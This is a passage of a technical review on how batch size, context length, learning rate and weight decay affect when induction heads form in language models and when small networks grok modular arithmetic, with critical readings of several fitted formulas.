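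These models had been trained on 20 billion tokens, and the study shows that sinks are still forming at that stage. In a related comparison, the share of sinks rose from 36 percent at 20 billion tokens to 77 percent at 100 billion in a model trained with a special token at the start of each text, and from 10 to 80 percent in a model trained without it. When the share is rising this fast, a modest delay can look like a large reduction in the number of sinks. Measuring both runs at many checkpoints would show whether one is behind the other or levels off at a lower value.

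## Batch size and context length

The batch size can change when a circuit forms even if the learning rate schedule stays the same. With a larger batch, each update uses more text and has a more accurate gradient. Aoyama and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They fitted a formula that predicts when induction heads start to form from the batch size and the context length, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence. They didn't vary the learning rate, but comparing their formula with the Pythia schedule gives a rough test of whether the accumulated learning rate predicts when circuits form.

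### A formula for the formation date

For batches of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens each, the formula gives the number of updates before induction heads start to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained 29 of these themselves, all with 350 million parameters or fewer, and took the other six from Pythia. They dated circuit formation in each model by the first knot of its prefix-matching curve.

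The numerator is about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the denominator is $2.79 \times 73.5$, or about 205, so the formula predicts update 2,800. With 512 sequences, the denominator is about 739, so it predicts update 780. The unrounded coefficients give slightly later predictions, 2,900 and 810.

The next table compares the formula with the average dates (converted from logarithms) in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three seeds.

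| Batch | Context | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 |

The formula is good for a rough forecast, but its errors are large compared with the shifts a schedule change might cause. At a context length of 2,048, induction heads formed almost 60 percent later than predicted. The exponents are also uncertain. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to these six settings alone, the batch exponent rose from 0.37 to 0.47.

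They also tested the formula by fitting it to 28 models at a time and predicting the dates for the other seven. It explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance in those dates. Their headline figure, a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens, makes the formula look better than this because converting updates into tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by $BC$, which varies by a factor of thousands across the models. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every model would correlate strongly with the observed tokens after this conversion.

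Model size had no detectable effect ($p = 0.966$), but the 95 percent confidence interval is consistent with a tenfold larger model forming induction heads anywhere from 26 percent earlier to 33 percent later. All the models above 350 million parameters were also Pythia models, whose peak learning rates fall as their size grows, so opposite effects of size and learning rate could have cancelled out. The newly trained models all had the same peak learning rate, but the largest was only seven times the size of the smallest.

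### Earlier in updates, later in tokens

The number of updates and tokens needed to form induction heads both depend on batch size. According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. In the repeated runs, going from 16 to 512 sequences per batch cut the updates needed by a factor of four and raised the tokens needed by a factor of eight.

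This is easy to miss when all the models in a study use the same batch size. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) investigates an example. Early in training, a language model's predictions get better at explaining how long people take to read each word, but later they get worse. Earlier research on the Pythia models had put this turning point at about 2 billion tokens for every model size, which made the number look like a general constant.

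Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models with other batch sizes and found that, in three of four sets of reading data, the turning point moved along with the formation of attention heads. With batches of four sequences, induction heads appeared by 64 million tokens, compared with about 2 billion in Pythia. But the small-batch models took more updates to form them, about 15,600 compared with 950 for Pythia.

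These dates are later than the formula's values of about 4,700 and 390 updates, partly because Aoyama and Wilcox dated formation by the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score exceeded a threshold, not by the start of its rise. Their checkpoints were also about a factor of two apart, but that is far too little to explain a thirtyfold difference in tokens. Batch size also shifted the timing of heads that follow grammatical relations between words, so the effect isn't limited to induction heads.

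### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the true gradient $G$, which one would get by averaging over all possible text. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, a batch of $B$ examples gives an estimate with covariance $\Sigma/B$. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

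$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The numerator adds up the variances of all the gradient's components. With the best learning rate for each batch size, one update lowers the loss by

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from an exact gradient. If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 gives 9 percent of the maximum, a batch of 1,000 gives half, and a batch of 10,000 gives 91 percent.

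Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given loss:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

Well below the critical batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed and barely changes the number of examples. Well above it, doubling the batch saves few updates, so the number of examples nearly doubles. The formula for induction heads lies between these extremes, perhaps because it averages over runs on both sides of $B_{\text{crit}}$.

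Aoyama and colleagues suspect something like this, because the formation date changed little once batches exceeded 128 sequences. In the repeated runs, going from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the updates needed by only 16 percent, whereas the formula predicts 40 percent. However, the date for batches of 128 is very uncertain because it falls between checkpoints at about updates 760 and 1,530. All three seeds used the same checkpoints, so their close agreement doesn't remove this uncertainty.

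### The critical batch size early in training

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly at different points in training. They continued training from checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches.

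The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller, so it isn't a reliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size directly.

Induction heads form early, when the critical batch size is probably still rising. A batch that is efficient for most of a run could therefore be wastefully large while they form, which would help explain why models trained with large batches need more tokens to form them. But Merrill and colleagues can't show how large the critical batch size is at that point, because each of their tests lasts 2 billion tokens, and most of the models in the formula formed induction heads in fewer tokens than that.

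The two OLMo models had similar curves. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) likewise found that critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not model size, in models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. This fits the lack of a clear size effect in the formula, if gradient noise helps determine when circuits form.

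Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to train a 1-billion-parameter model, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice. The run took 43 percent fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly lower loss. They didn't look for induction heads, but the formula suggests that such a run would form them after fewer tokens than a run with large batches from the start.

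### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

McCandlish and colleagues assume that the learning rate suits each batch size, but Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for every batch size. A rough calculation for Adam shows why larger batches can still make a circuit form after fewer updates. Let $g$ be the true gradient for one weight and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its gradient from a single sequence. Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, including their noise, so the weight's average movement in the useful direction is about

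$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+\sigma^2/B}}$$

When noise dominates, the useful movement per update is about $\eta g\sqrt{B}/\sigma$, so a batch four times as large doubles it. When there is little noise, the movement is about $\eta$ and the batch size no longer matters. The number of updates needed should therefore fall in inverse proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0 and 0.5, and the fitted exponent of 0.37 is in this range. Two runs with the same accumulated learning rate but different batch sizes can therefore have made different amounts of progress.

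Engineers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size to keep progress per token roughly constant. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they usually multiply both by the same factor. For Adam, they scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size $B$, because when gradient noise dominates, the useful part of each update already grows in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$. Quadrupling the batch size would therefore mean quadrupling the learning rate for SGD and doubling it for Adam.

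If Aoyama and colleagues had used the square-root rule, the number of tokens needed to form induction heads might have depended much less on batch size. If the number of updates is also inversely proportional to the learning rate, as the clock predicts, it would fall as $B^{-0.87}$ instead of $B^{-0.37}$, and the number of tokens would rise only as $B^{0.13}$. A batch 32 times as large would then delay induction heads by a factor of about 1.6 in tokens, instead of about 9. The strong effect of batch size on the token count may therefore come largely from keeping the learning rate fixed. None of these studies tested this, but a few small training runs would be enough to do so.

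### What the formula implies about learning rate

All 29 newly trained models had a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, a warmup of 1 percent of the run and a cosine decay, so the formula's lack of a learning rate term is not evidence of whether the learning rate matters.

The number of warmup updates did vary, because warmup took 1% of each run and every run lasted 1 billion tokens. Warmup lasted about 610 updates with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, but only 19 with 512 sequences of that length. By the clock, the longer warmup would delay induction heads by about 300 updates, or a tenth of the updates before they formed, so it can explain only a small part of the batch effect. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens, warmup lasted about 9,800 updates and could account for nearly a quarter of the updates before induction heads formed.

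The Pythia models offer a rough test because their learning rate schedule was different. The formula predicts that their induction heads began to form at about update 390, when the learning rate was 27 percent of its peak. By then, a Pythia model had done the equivalent of about 53 updates at the peak rate. The run with batches of 512 had done the equivalent of about 770 by the time its induction heads were predicted to start forming, for an accumulated learning rate of about 0.38. Accounting for its cosine decay would lower this total by at most an eighth.

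| Pythia model | Accumulated learning rate at update 390 | Total in the batch-512 run, relative to Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.053 | 7 times |
| 410M and 1B | 0.016 | 24 times |
| 6.9B | 0.006 | 60 times |

If induction heads formed at the same accumulated learning rate in every model, these totals would be equal. Pythia's larger batches and longer contexts explain some of the gap, but according to the formula they only halve the number of updates needed. This is fairly good evidence that no single total applies to all language models.

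It is much weaker evidence against using the clock to compare two schedules for the same model. The models differ in width, so the same learning rate can affect each differently. Their initial weights may also differ in size, which would give them different effective learning rates. The fairest comparison for the 50-million-parameter model trained with batches of 512 is probably the 70M model, which is closest to it in size. The gap between those two is the smallest.

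The training text differed too. Aoyama and colleagues trained on web pages, while the Pythia models used the Pile, which is far more repetitive. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, a repeated token was followed by the same token as before 54 percent of the time in the Pile, but only 14 percent in the web text. In separate experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, more repetition mainly made induction heads grow faster once they had started to form, so it may not explain much of a gap in when they start.

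The result also depends heavily on how one dates the heads. Aoyama and Wilcox date them to update 950 in the 410M model, when the accumulated learning rate was about 0.095. Their dating narrows the gap from 24 times to 4 for this model and almost closes it for the 70M model. But this comparison is too favourable to the clock, because the same threshold would probably also date the heads later in the batch-512 run.

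### Longer contexts

The formula predicts that doubling the context length makes induction heads form after 35 percent fewer updates and 30 percent more tokens. The larger number of tokens per update can't be the only reason for the drop in updates. A batch of 64 sequences of 256 tokens contains as much text as one of 16 sequences of 1,024, but the formula gives about 4,000 updates for the first and 2,800 for the second. Longer sequences also contain more repeated pairs of tokens, which give the model more opportunities to benefit from induction.

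Longer contexts had the opposite effect in artificial tasks. Zucchet and colleagues found that they lengthened plateaus, and Muşat and colleagues proved that they delay induction in their simplified transformer. In those tasks the model answers one question at the end of each sequence, so a longer sequence adds distractions but no extra questions. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer sequence gives it more to learn from at each update.

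Aoyama and colleagues suggest that both effects occur in language models, and that as contexts get longer, the benefits level off while finding the right token keeps getting harder. The repeated runs fit this explanation. Lengthening the context from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates by a factor of 3, and going from 256 to 1,024 cut it by a factor of 2.1. Doubling it again to 2,048 cut the number by only 11 percent. With batches of 128 sequences, the longest contexts may even have delayed induction heads, though Aoyama and colleagues caution that this reversal may not be systematic. The formula probably shouldn't be extended to the much longer contexts of current models.

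Muşat and colleagues suggest that when related items cluster together in a text, the effect is like shortening the context, because the item the model needs is closer. If so, the nominal context length could be a poor guide to how hard the search is.

Context length can also determine whether induction heads form. With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, none formed within 1 billion tokens of training. Larger batches led to weaker induction heads, with lower prefix-matching scores at the end of training. The heads may have had less time to develop, since a run with batches of 512 lasted only about 1,900 updates and the heads didn't begin to form until after more than 800 of them. Batches of 64 gave the lowest final loss, so forming induction heads after fewer updates didn't always produce a better model.

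### Batch size and other mechanisms

Batch size doesn't seem to affect every attention mechanism. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, attention sinks were about equally common in models trained with small and large batches, although validation loss fell from 3.92 to 3.68 as batch size increased.

This doesn't contradict the results for induction heads, because the study counted sinks in the trained models and didn't track when they formed at each batch size. Sinks could have appeared earlier with larger batches and still ended up equally common. The smallest batch, 0.25 million tokens, was about twice the size at which the formation time of induction heads seemed to level off, so the experiment may not have covered the range where batch size matters most. The larger batches also involved more passes over the same 5 billion tokens, which could have hidden an effect.

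*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training Pythia 160M on text that included invented facts about categories. The model learned to extend a property to other members of the same category more slowly with batches of 1,024 sequences than with batches of 32. But every batch contained the same number of sequences with invented facts, so these made up a 32 times smaller share of the larger batches. This dilution could explain the delay without any effect of batch size itself. With both batch sizes, the model was best at recalling facts it had seen, worse at extending them within a category, and worst at extending them to other categories.

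## Learning rate and delayed generalization

Few experiments on language models vary the learning rate, the data and the model size together, because each run is expensive. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic are cheap enough to train hundreds of times, and they also undergo an abrupt change, the delayed generalization known as grokking.

### How a network groks addition

Addition modulo 97 gives the remainder after dividing a sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of these pairs and tested it on the other half, using ten random seeds. The network reached 99 percent accuracy on the training pairs by about update 800, but didn't reach it on the test pairs until about update 1,840, on average.

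A network can memorize the training answers one by one, which doesn't help with any other pair. It can also learn a general method that treats numbers as angles. If the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/97$ for some whole number $k$, then adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn brings the sum back to the start, as modular addition requires. The network can give each possible answer $c$ the score

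$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{97}$$

which is highest for the right answer. As Truong and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues found circuits of this kind in trained networks in 2023.

Networks learn to memorize faster than they learn to generalize, but memorizing seems to need larger weights. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient almost vanishes, and weight decay then favours whichever solution gives the same answers with smaller weights. In Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), all twelve runs with weight decay grokked, on average at about update 2,700. Only one of the twelve matched runs without weight decay grokked, at update 41,700.

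The general circuit probably starts to form before test accuracy rises. Truong and colleagues measured how much of the network's output signal lay at frequencies that the finished circuit doesn't use. For a table of memorized answers, this share should be about 80 percent or more, but it was about 12 percent before generalization and 0.2 percent after it. They measured this only every 500 updates, so the results can't show how early the circuit began to form.

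### A delay law based on shrinking weights

Truong and colleagues derive the length of the delay from weight decay alone. If the gradient is zero after memorization, each update only shrinks the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. After $t$ updates, the norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$, which measures the overall size of the weights, has fallen by a factor of about $e^{\eta\lambda t}$. Suppose that the network generalizes when the norm has fallen from its value at memorization to the value typical of the general solution. The delay is then

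$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert}$$

Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should halve the delay. In the standard set-up, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, the squared norm fell from about 3,900 to 300. The formula gives a delay of about 1,280 updates, reasonably close to the measured average of 1,000.

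The agreement is partly luck. The squared norm shrank by about 0.14 percent per update. Truong and colleagues compare this with 0.1 percent and conclude that Adam speeds up the shrinking by 41 percent. But 0.1 percent is the rate at which weight decay alone would shrink the norm. It would shrink the squared norm by 0.2 percent, so the weights shrank more slowly than the derivation assumes, presumably because the gradient still opposed the decay.

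The next table gives the results of their learning rate sweep, with five seeds per rate and the weight decay fixed at 1. One run at the lowest rate never generalized.

| Learning rate | Mean updates to generalize | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.8 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.6 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.0 |

If time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the last column would be constant. Truong and colleagues fitted a straight line to time against $1/\eta$, got an $R^2$ of 0.92, and took this as confirmation of the law. However, the slowest runs dominate such a fit, and the line predicts generalization at about update −5,400 for the highest rate. A rate 20 times lower took 119 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of about −1.6 rather than the −1 the law predicts.

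Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorization may depend on the learning rate. This can't plausibly explain the whole gap, because the norm enters only through a logarithm. To raise the last column from 1.8 to 10.0, the squared norm would have to fall by a factor of about two million instead of 13.

The law predicts the effect of weight decay more accurately. According to the reported figures, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the delay after memorization about twelvefold, close to the predicted factor of ten. The total time fell only sixfold, from 12,700 updates to 2,100, because stronger decay doesn't speed up memorization.

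No run with a weight decay of 0.01 or less grokked within 15,000 updates. Truong and colleagues treat this as a separate regime in which grokking doesn't occur, but their own law implies a delay of roughly 120,000 updates at a decay of 0.01, so these runs may have ended too early. The evidence that grokking fails is more convincing at high decay. Only three of ten runs grokked at a decay of 2, and none did at 5, apparently because the weights shrank too fast for the network to memorize the training data.

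### What doubling each setting does

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied more settings at once. The study trained networks with two hidden layers and no attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, computing each gradient on the whole training set. It combined four learning rates, four weight decays, four training fractions and three widths, mostly with one seed each. Of 384 runs, 28 diverged and 297 grokked within 150,000 updates. For these 297, the best fit to the time at which test accuracy passed 95 percent was

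$$T_{\text{grok}} \approx \frac{C}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\eta^{0.50}\;H^{0.27}}$$

where $D$ is the fraction of all pairs used for training, $H$ the width and $C$ a constant. The $R^2$ was 0.73. The table applies the formula to a network that would otherwise generalize at update 10,000.

| Setting | Update after doubling it | Range tested | Speed-up across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | 2,400 | 0.3 to 0.97 | 11 times |
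| Weight decay | 6,400 | 0.1 to 3 | 9 times |
| Learning rate | 7,100 | 0.001 to 0.03 | 5.5 times |
| Width | 8,300 | 128 to 512 | 1.5 times |

By this formula, matching one doubling of the data takes a 17-fold increase in the learning rate. Kataria concludes that data is the main driver, which is right per doubling. But the data can't grow beyond the full set of pairs, whereas the learning rate and weight decay each varied by a factor of 30. Over the ranges tested, weight decay mattered nearly as much as data, and the learning rate about half as much.

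The formula is too rough for precise forecasts. When Kataria left out all runs with one value of a setting and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. That is about as large as the effect of doubling the learning rate, which changes the predicted time by a factor of 1.4.

Weight decay also affected whether networks grokked within the limit. Nearly all did at a decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorizing is stable below a critical value near 1. Truong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which every run grokked at 0.1 and most failed at 2. Any critical value therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

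### The same operations grok at every rate

Xu's learning rate sweep separates when grokking happens from whether it happens at all. The sweep covered six operations modulo 97, six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, and three seeds, for 108 runs of a two-layer transformer, all with a weight decay of 1.

Addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$ grokked at all six learning rates, while $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$ did not grok at any of them. The four that grokked did so, on average, at about update 136,000 at the lowest rate and about update 200 at the highest. The limit of 200,000 updates left little time for harder operations at the lowest rate, but at the highest it was about a thousand times what the easier ones needed. The limit therefore can't easily explain why two operations failed at every rate.

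Each run used a constant learning rate, so its accumulated learning rate is the rate times the number of updates. When grokking occurred, this total was about 4.1 at the lowest rate, 2.7 at 0.001 and 2.0 at the highest. The number of updates before grokking varied by a factor of 680 across the runs, but the total varied by only a factor of two. This is probably the clearest support from any experiment on abrupt learning for using the accumulated learning rate as a measure of training time.

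In the same runs, Xu also measured how much the order of two updates affects the resulting weights, which indicates how curved the loss is. At the standard learning rate of 0.001, this quantity began to rise at roughly update 1,600, before every grokking transition. At a rate 33 times lower, it began to rise at roughly update 8,000, only five times as late. The lower rate therefore lengthened the time between the rise and generalization far more than the time before the rise. The measure wouldn't reliably predict grokking, since it also rose in the two operations that never grokked.

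### Why the learning rate exponents differ

The three sweeps give quite different results for the same question. Xu's exponent is estimated here from the average dates at the lowest and highest learning rates.

| Study | Learning rates | Exponent for total time |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 0.0001 to 0.002 | −1.6 |
| Xu | 0.00003 to 0.01 | −1.1 |
| Kataria | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.5 |

If networks generalized once their accumulated learning rate reached a fixed total, the number of steps required would be inversely proportional to the learning rate, giving an exponent of −1. Only Xu reports an exponent close to this. At higher learning rates, networks needed a smaller accumulated total in the experiments of Truong and colleagues, but a larger one in Kataria's.

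The learning rates themselves might explain this if raising the rate helps less when it is already high. Kataria's range starts near the top of the range used by Truong and colleagues, who found that doubling the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 roughly halved the time. But in Xu's experiments the times kept falling at about the same pace up to 0.01, so this pattern can't be general.

Kataria's method probably also makes the effects look weaker. The fit leaves out the 59 completed runs that hadn't grokked by update 150,000, which would have had the longest times. It also uses the total time instead of the delay after memorization. In Truong and colleagues' results, that choice alone changes the exponent for weight decay from about −1.1 to −0.8.

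The average exponent also hides differences between settings. When Kataria included interactions between settings in the fit, the coefficient for data fraction and learning rate was positive, so a higher rate helps less when there is more data. (The paper's text describes the opposite effect.) If the fit measured each setting relative to its average, the exponent for the learning rate would range from about −0.8 with 30 percent of the pairs to −0.2 with 97 percent. This is plausible, because a network that sees almost every pair generalizes within a few hundred updates, which leaves little delay to shorten. With half the pairs and a width of 128, the closest match to the other two studies, the exponent would be about −0.8.

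Normalization offers another route to an exponent of one half. Suppose that the scale of a weight matrix $W$ doesn't affect the output and that each Adam update has size $c\eta$, at right angles to the weights. Each update then adds $c^2\eta^2$ to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. The two balance when

$$\lVert W\rVert = c\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\eta}{\lVert W\rVert} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{c}$$

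Doubling the learning rate or the weight decay would then raise the effective learning rate (the learning rate relative to the size of the weights) by only 41 percent. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, reported results that fit this. In normalized transformers, generalization time scaled with weight decay to the power of about −0.5. In a simpler network, the exponent was about −0.9 without normalization and −0.45 with full normalization.

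This doesn't resolve the disagreement about learning rates. Kataria's network has an exponent of −0.5 despite having no normalization layers, and Xu's has an exponent of −1.1 despite having them. An exponent of −1 is a sensible first guess for a new setup, but the results don't support treating any one value as a constant of grokking.

### Bringing on generalization by raising the learning rate

All these sweeps compare runs with a constant learning rate. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) instead raised the rate partway through training, which let them choose roughly when a network generalized. They trained a transformer with one attention block on addition modulo 117, using 20 percent of the pairs, for a million updates. The networks usually fitted the training pairs within about a thousand updates.

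Lyle and colleagues first tested whether the weights have to shrink for grokking to occur. In some runs they let the weight norm change freely, and in others they periodically rescaled the weights to keep it roughly constant. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, while the others did so only with strong weight decay. This result is difficult to reconcile with Truong and colleagues' argument that grokking requires the norm to fall. Lyle and colleagues instead attribute grokking to a high effective learning rate. On their account, weight decay helps because it shrinks the weights, so the same update changes them by a larger proportion.

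A high effective learning rate didn't always lead to generalization. With layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state, the networks with rescaled weights never generalized. The proposed explanation is that normalization makes the inputs to attention much larger, so each head concentrates on very few positions and becomes hard to retrain. A network could normally fix this by shrinking its query and key weights, but rescaling the weights prevents that. Applying weight decay to the trainable scale factors of the normalization layers solved the problem.

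The main experiment used this repaired version. Each network first trained at a learning rate too low for grokking, for a length of time that varied between runs. The rate then rose to a peak over 1,000 updates and fell again along a cosine. With a peak of 0.01, the networks generalized after the rise, even when they had trained at the low rate for several hundred thousand updates. With a peak of 0.001, the hidden units' activity changed too little for the networks to generalize.

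This result is the strongest evidence that a learning rate schedule can determine when an abrupt change happens. The task, data and architecture stayed the same, and the timing of the change followed the rise in the learning rate. Grokking therefore doesn't happen at a fixed point in training, at least in this set-up. The result also shows that a network can still learn the general solution after spending most of its training memorizing.

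The accumulated learning rate can explain the successful runs, because it hardly grows during the wait. It explains the failures at 0.001 less well, because it implies only that generalization should be delayed about tenfold. Lyle and colleagues describe generalization at a suitable rate as rapid, so runs of a million updates were probably long enough to include such a delay. There may instead be a minimum effective rate below which the network's features barely change, similar to the threshold that Ahn and colleagues found for a learned bias. Any such minimum must depend on the set-up, since Xu's networks grokked at rates far below 0.001, with strong weight decay and more data.

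### How large a model must be to grok

Some networks generalize without any delay. Song and Ye argue that this depends on whether the network memorizes or generalizes faster, which is determined by its size. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the pairs for division modulo ten primes, with ten seeds per size. To measure memorization separately, they trained the same models on random labels with the same amount of information.

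The smallest models learned neither the training pairs nor the general rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized as soon as they fitted the training pairs, and still larger ones memorized first and generalized later. Larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more, so beyond a certain size it came first.

Their measurements make this concrete. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs, each with about 6.8 bits of information, for a total of about 43,000 bits. These transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize everything. Song and Ye fitted formulas for the two times, in passes through the training set:

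$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.94\,e^{15.5 f}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.0\times10^{8}\,p^{-0.45}\,P^{-1.11}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, $p$ is the prime, and $P$ is the number of parameters. With 200,000 parameters, the formulas give about 210 passes to memorize and 125 to generalize, so generalization should not be delayed. With 300,000, they give about 50 passes to memorize and 80 to generalize, so the network should memorize first. A model can therefore have several times the capacity it needs to memorize and still generalize immediately.

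Across the ten primes, the model size at which the measured times crossed predicted the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although grokking actually began at sizes about a third smaller. The formulas also predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right. A few sizes grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199. However, "consistently" here means a delay of at least one pass in all ten seeds, so it counts very short delays and excludes sizes at which only nine seeds grokked.

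If a higher learning rate speeds up memorizing and generalizing by the same factor, the delay gets shorter but the size at which grokking begins stays the same. Song and Ye tried five learning rates, but could determine both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 6 of 25 cases, too few to settle this. A smaller test suggests that a higher rate doesn't always speed up memorization. A wide model memorized random labels in 120 passes at a rate of 0.0001, 42 at 0.0003 and 17 at 0.001. A narrower model took about 1,500, 560 and 810 passes at the same rates, so it memorized more slowly at the highest rate than at the middle one.

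### What carries over to language models

Grokking depends on repetition. Xu's networks generalized on addition after training on each pair about 300 times at the standard learning rate. Language models train on most of their text once or a few times, so they can't reach zero training loss and then generalize later through weight decay.

They also have far more data than they could memorize. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 0.8 billion bits. Pythia's training run has 300 billion tokens, which even at one bit per token is several hundred times what the model could store. The storage figure comes from tiny transformers, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Models could still memorize before they generalize on a small part of the data that repeats often, or when developers fine-tune them on a small dataset for many passes.

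The norm-based law almost certainly doesn't explain when induction heads form. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both common in language models, weight decay shrinks the weights by less than 10 percent in 3,000 updates. Pythia 1B already had induction heads by then. Their delay more likely arises because several parts have to develop together, as in Singh and colleagues' task, where memorizing was impossible.

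The effective learning rate is more likely to matter outside arithmetic, because its effect doesn't depend on the network memorizing first. Lyle and colleagues found some support for this in image classifiers. A classifier trained first on a small part of its data usually ends up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. Raising the learning rate again when the rest of the data arrived removed this disadvantage, as long as the weights hadn't grown by then.

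Their experiment with delayed increases in learning rate would be fairly easy to repeat on a small language model. Qu and Liu's model formed no induction heads in 50,000 updates at a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, but formed them at ten times that rate after a short warmup. Raising the rate at different points late in the low-rate run would show whether induction heads form soon after each increase or whether the model has lost the ability to form them.

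## Learning rate decay and late gains

With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss falls slowly for most of training and then drops sharply as the learning rate comes down. If an ability also appears at that point, its mechanism may have just formed, or it may have formed much earlier and only now begun to show in the outputs. Decay comes too late to matter much for induction heads, but it could change when later mechanisms appear to form.

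### Acquired and revealed gains

A gain that appears during learning rate decay is acquired if the mechanism behind it forms in that period, and revealed if the mechanism already existed but something hid its effect, such as the random jitter that large updates add to the weights.

To tell the two apart, a researcher needs at least two copies of the checkpoint at which decay begins. One copy continues at the old learning rate and the other decays, and both read the same text. The copy at the old rate shows which gains would have come anyway. Three further tests apply to the network as it was before decay:

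| Test before decay | If decay acquires the gain | If decay reveals the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the hidden states for the relevant information | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
| Remove the heads of the finished circuit | Little effect | The right answers already become less likely |
| Average the weights of several recent checkpoints | The ability is still missing | The ability largely appears |

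The averaging test works because the jitter differs from one checkpoint to the next, so averaging the checkpoints partly cancels it without adding any training. A real gain can also come partly from reduced jitter and partly from further training.

### A feature that appeared only after the rate fell

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, gave an early example of what looks like an acquired gain. They trained a two-layer network on artificial data with two kinds of pattern, one noisy but easy to fit and the other with little noise but requiring a more complicated rule. When the learning rate was small from the start, the network memorized the low-noise pattern first and then learned the noisy one poorly. With a large initial rate, it learned the noisy pattern first and the low-noise one only after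 the rate fell.

They then added a small patch to photographs that identified the correct class. An image classifier with a small initial rate used the patch immediately, and its accuracy on unmodified photographs suffered. The predictions of a classifier with a large initial rate did not depend on the patch until after the rate decayed. This is evidence that a high rate can keep a network from using a feature it could otherwise learn quickly, though a probe might still have found traces of the patch before the decay.

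### The valley picture

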